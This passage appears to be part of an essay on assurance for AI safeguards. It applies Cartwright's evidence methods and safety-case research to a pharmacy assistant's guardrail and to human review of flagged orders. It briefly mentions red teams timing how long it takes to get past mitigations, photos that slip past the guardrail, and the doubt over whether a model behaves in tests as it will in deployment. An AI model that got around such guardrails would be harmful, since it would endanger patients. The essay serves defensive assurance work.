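### Eight kinds of evidence

Cartwright and colleagues list eight kinds of fact that bear on whether a causal step will work. Cartwright makes such a list by asking what has to happen for a cause to lead to its effect. The table applies the list to the step from the flag to the stopped order, which the old chatbot didn't have. The strengths follow Cartwright and colleagues, and the pharmacy examples are new. The company could collect most of this evidence by connecting the assistant to a copy of the ordering system with invented patients.

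| Kind of fact | Example here | Support for the step if true | Evidence against the step if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause occurs | The log records a flag | Weak | Strong |
| The effect occurs | The order doesn't go out | Weak, but stronger if there was also a flag | Strong |
| No other cause explains the effect | The medicine was in stock and the model tried to order it | Strong if the order also stopped, but hard to establish | Strong, with an exception |
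| The timing and size are right | The whole order stops, immediately after the flag | Fairly strong | Moderately strong |
| The support factors are present | The ordering software waits for the verdict, and a pharmacist who reads Spanish is on duty | Strong if there is also a flag and nothing derails the step | Considerable |
| Derailers are absent or guarded against | Pharmacists don't release dangerous orders out of habit | Weak alone, strong with a flag and all the support factors | Strong |
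| The activity occurs | The ordering software receives the flag and holds the order, and the pharmacist cancels it | Very strong | Very strong |
| The underlying system allows it | The ordering software is able to hold an order | Very weak | Strong |

The exception in the third row concerns effects with a threshold, such as whether an order goes out. If the model declines Ana's order and the guardrail also flags it, both may have worked, although either would have been enough. To test the flag without the model, the company can have testers submit dangerous orders directly.

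Cartwright and colleagues warn that evidence of the activity is hard to get before a policy starts. It's easier to get for software, because the company can run it and read the log. But the log from a short test can't show how a tired pharmacist will treat the fortieth flag of the day. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes giving credit for human oversight only after someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. The pharmacy could plant invented dangerous orders among the real ones and make sure that no invented order leaves the building.

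The other steps need different evidence. The Spanish test of the guardrail should include harmless requests with similar wording, to check that it doesn't flag nearly everything. For the last step, a patient staying well after the guardrail stops an order is weak evidence, because many of these patients would have been fine anyway.

A gap in the evidence doesn't count against a step. If the company doesn't know whether a Spanish-speaking pharmacist works at night, it should find out rather than assume either answer.

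### Evidence-role maps

A fact is useful as evidence only if it is true and bears on the claim. Cartwright and colleagues therefore pair each fact with a relevance claim, which explains why the fact matters, and arrange the pairs in an evidence-role map.

Their example is a roof that lost some tiles, perhaps in a strong wind. The fact is that a nearby wind gauge recorded a strong wind. The relevance claim is that if the gauge recorded a strong wind, it was very likely windy. If the gauge turns out to be badly rusted, factory tests on new gauges are little evidence of its accuracy, and the relevance claim loses much of its support. The map also shows that separate evidence, such as people having felt the wind, is unaffected.

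Suppose the pharmacy's guardrail flags 184 of 200 dangerous requests in a Spanish test. Part of the map might look like this:

- Main claim: the guardrail flags openly dangerous requests from the pharmacy's patients.
  - Fact: it flagged 184 of 200 such requests in a Spanish test.
  - Relevance claim: patients will write much as the test requests do.
    - Fact: pharmacists with Spanish-speaking patients wrote the requests.
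    - Relevance claim: these pharmacists know how their patients write.
  - Fact: it flagged 96% of such requests in English.
  - Relevance claim: it recognises the same dangers in both languages.

The company then learns that the pharmacists wrote the requests in English and a program translated them. It is still true that the guardrail flagged 184 of the 200 requests, but the company now has much less reason to think patients write like the translated requests. The English test result is unaffected, but its relevance to the new deployment was doubtful from the start because guardrails vary so much in how well they work outside English.

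### The weakest-step rule

Cartwright and colleagues apply the rule about an argument's shakiest premise to causal paths, so the case for a path can be no stronger than the case for its weakest step. This is again only an upper limit. If three independent steps each have a 90% chance of working, the chance that all three work is 73%. If the steps aren't independent, that chance could be anywhere from 70%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if all three always fail together. For the pharmacy's four steps, at 90% each, the chance is 66% if the steps are independent and between 60% and 90% if they aren't.

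Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through part of an argument about cyberattacks in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, one would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. They doubt that anyone could reach that level in practice. They also note that more thorough arguments tend to score lower, because each extra component adds some doubt. The pharmacy could raise its score without making anyone safer, by describing the path in two steps instead of four.

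The rule is more useful for deciding which step to improve. Suppose a path has four independent steps, three with a 95% chance of working and the fourth with a 60% chance. The whole path then has a 51% chance of working. Making the first three steps perfect would raise this only to 60%, while raising the fourth to 95% would bring it to 81%.

Good evidence that each step works may not show that the whole process works. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and lawyers who catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. If the tool overlooks a decisive case in 20% of its drafts and the lawyers don't search for one, a fifth of the final memos will be defective. Both original figures are still correct, but neither study tested for missing cases.

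Something similar could happen at the pharmacy. Suppose pharmacists keep 98% of dangerous orders like Ana's on hold, but only 40% of those like Luis's. In a study where nine in ten flagged orders are like Ana's, the pharmacists hold 92% overall. The company then gives access to records to the guardrail, which now flags 92% of each kind. Multiplying the two 92% figures suggests that the pharmacy will stop 85% of dangerous orders. But if half of the dangerous orders are like Luis's, it will stop only 63%. Reporting the pharmacists' results separately for each kind of order would have revealed the problem.

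The rule also covers only one path. If the model independently declined to place half of the remaining dangerous orders, the total stopped would rise from 63% to 82%. But independence is doubtful, because orders like Luis's are hard for the model to recognise too.

### Comparison with safety cases

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence.

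*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches a safety case for an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. A red team measures how long it takes to get past the mitigations, and a model of attackers' behaviour turns those times into an estimate of risk. Several of the safety case's narrower claims are relevance claims, though the paper doesn't call them that. One is that the test requests represent what users will ask, and another is that the assistant behaves in the tests as it will in deployment.

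A safety case covers more than Cartwright's method, which is only for judging whether a measure will contribute to a result. The pharmacy could show that the guardrail protects Ana and still have an assistant that is unsafe because it sometimes orders the wrong dose. The pharmacy needs a safety case for the whole assistant, and can use Cartwright's questions for the parts of that case that rely on the guardrail.

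#### When the deployment changes

Traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, as *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out, while an AI agent's model, prompts and tools can all change. Old evidence may then lose its value in ways that are easy to overlook. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give the example of a method for judging whether software has passed its tests, which engineers validated on the previous version before the requirements changed slightly. The old validation is no evidence that the method correctly judges software against the changed requirements. The same applies if the company has checked an AI judge only on English answers but uses it to score the assistant's Spanish ones.

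Redoing the whole assurance case after each change would be wasteful. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a new component may need only a local check if it still meets the same specification, but a change at the boundary between components can undermine several later claims. Letting a chatbot place orders seems to be a boundary change. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives a formal method for identifying which evidence still holds and which needs rechecking. In its example of a medical infusion device, versions without a visual display keep all their assurance if the old case covered them.

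Srivastava's proposal is less formal. It lists the components that each piece of evidence depends on and how critical each one is. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, while a small change to a less important one may leave it valid. If the pharmacy replaced the model, for example, it would have to repeat its tests of whether the model places dangerous orders, but it could keep the results from testers who sent Spanish messages straight to the guardrail. Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

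Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, studied how well such lists work in 714 public machine-learning projects that use a tool called DVC. For each stage of a project, such as training or evaluation, developers list the files it depends on, and DVC reuses the old result if none of them has changed. Over 38,083 saved changes, this rule avoided 83.4% of the work. But after 3.3% of the changes, DVC reused a result even though the stage's code or settings had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the projects. In 14 of 40 such cases sampled, the change could plausibly have altered the result.

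In one case, the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, changed a line in the script that measures how fair its valuations are. The script wasn't on the list, so DVC would have kept the old measurements. Automatically listing the code that each stage uses would have cut the rate of such errors across all the projects from 3.3% to 0.4%, while still avoiding 81.6% of the work.

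### Cost and unknown factors

The map has 32 entries, covering eight kinds of evidence for each of four steps, and every entry may need its own relevance claim. A small pharmacy could reasonably object that this is too much work. Cartwright and colleagues reply that statistical tests are just as long when written out in full. This only partly answers the objection, because software runs the tests, but people would have to fill in the map.

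The company can often stop collecting evidence early. If it finds that photos bypass the guardrail, it doesn't need seven more kinds of evidence about whether the guardrail reads them. The effort should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do, so an assistant that only gives opening hours needs very little evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests attaching an estimated cost to each piece of evidence. After a change, the company can then rerun low-cost checks automatically and reserve people's time for complex or high-stakes ones.

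It is still uncertain whether the maps are worth making. According to CHESS's *Providing Credible Evidence For Singular Causal Claims*, Cartwright's research centre is trying them out on a child-protection programme called Signs of Safety. Even if that goes well, it won't show that companies that draw maps make better decisions than those that don't.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the method can only check factors somebody has thought to list. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a strict program to decide whether a release had valid evidence. It stopped eight of nine kinds of faulty evidence, and the one it missed involved a dependency that nobody had declared. Listing dependencies automatically helps with code, but it can't reveal that patients in one region call a medicine by another name.

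Outsiders may notice what a company's own staff miss. Barrett and colleagues recommend asking people outside the developer to look for weaknesses, and mention a missile defence system whose external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. Testing the whole path also helps, because a test order can go wrong for a reason that isn't on anyone's list. Random rechecks have a limited effect. In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's simulations, rerunning a tenth of the reused stages and fixing each gap found removed at most 22% of the errors.

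The company can also limit the damage from failures it hasn't foreseen. If the ordering software never sends more than a week's supply of sleeping tablets, a large order will do less harm, whatever went wrong earlier. None of this can show that the list is complete, so the company should be less confident than its figures alone would justify.

### A decision for each step

The company can rely on the old result that the guardrail reads incoming typed messages, provided the new assistant uses the same messaging software and a few test messages reach the guardrail. Photos need a design change, and the simplest is to switch off photo uploads until the guardrail can read them.

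The company should retest whether the guardrail flags requests like Ana's, using requests that Spanish speakers wrote in Spanish. Orders like Luis's need another design change, because the danger isn't in the message. A separate program should check every order against the patient's record and a list of known interactions.

No earlier result shows how often pharmacists will stop a dangerous order once it is flagged. Before testing this, the company should decide what share of planted dangerous orders they must stop. If they miss that target, the company could reduce false alarms or require a second pharmacist to approve each release. It should keep the refusal training but not count it as a safeguard until tests in Spanish, with the ordering tool connected, show that the model doesn't place dangerous orders.

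Stopping Ana's order isn't enough if nobody then helps her. If no Spanish-speaking pharmacist can phone patients at night, the company should not deploy the ordering function then, though the assistant could still answer questions about opening hours. Starting with 5% of patients would limit how many people a failure could hurt, but Srivastava doesn't accept this as a remedy for a severe harm, because everyone in the 5% could still suffer it.
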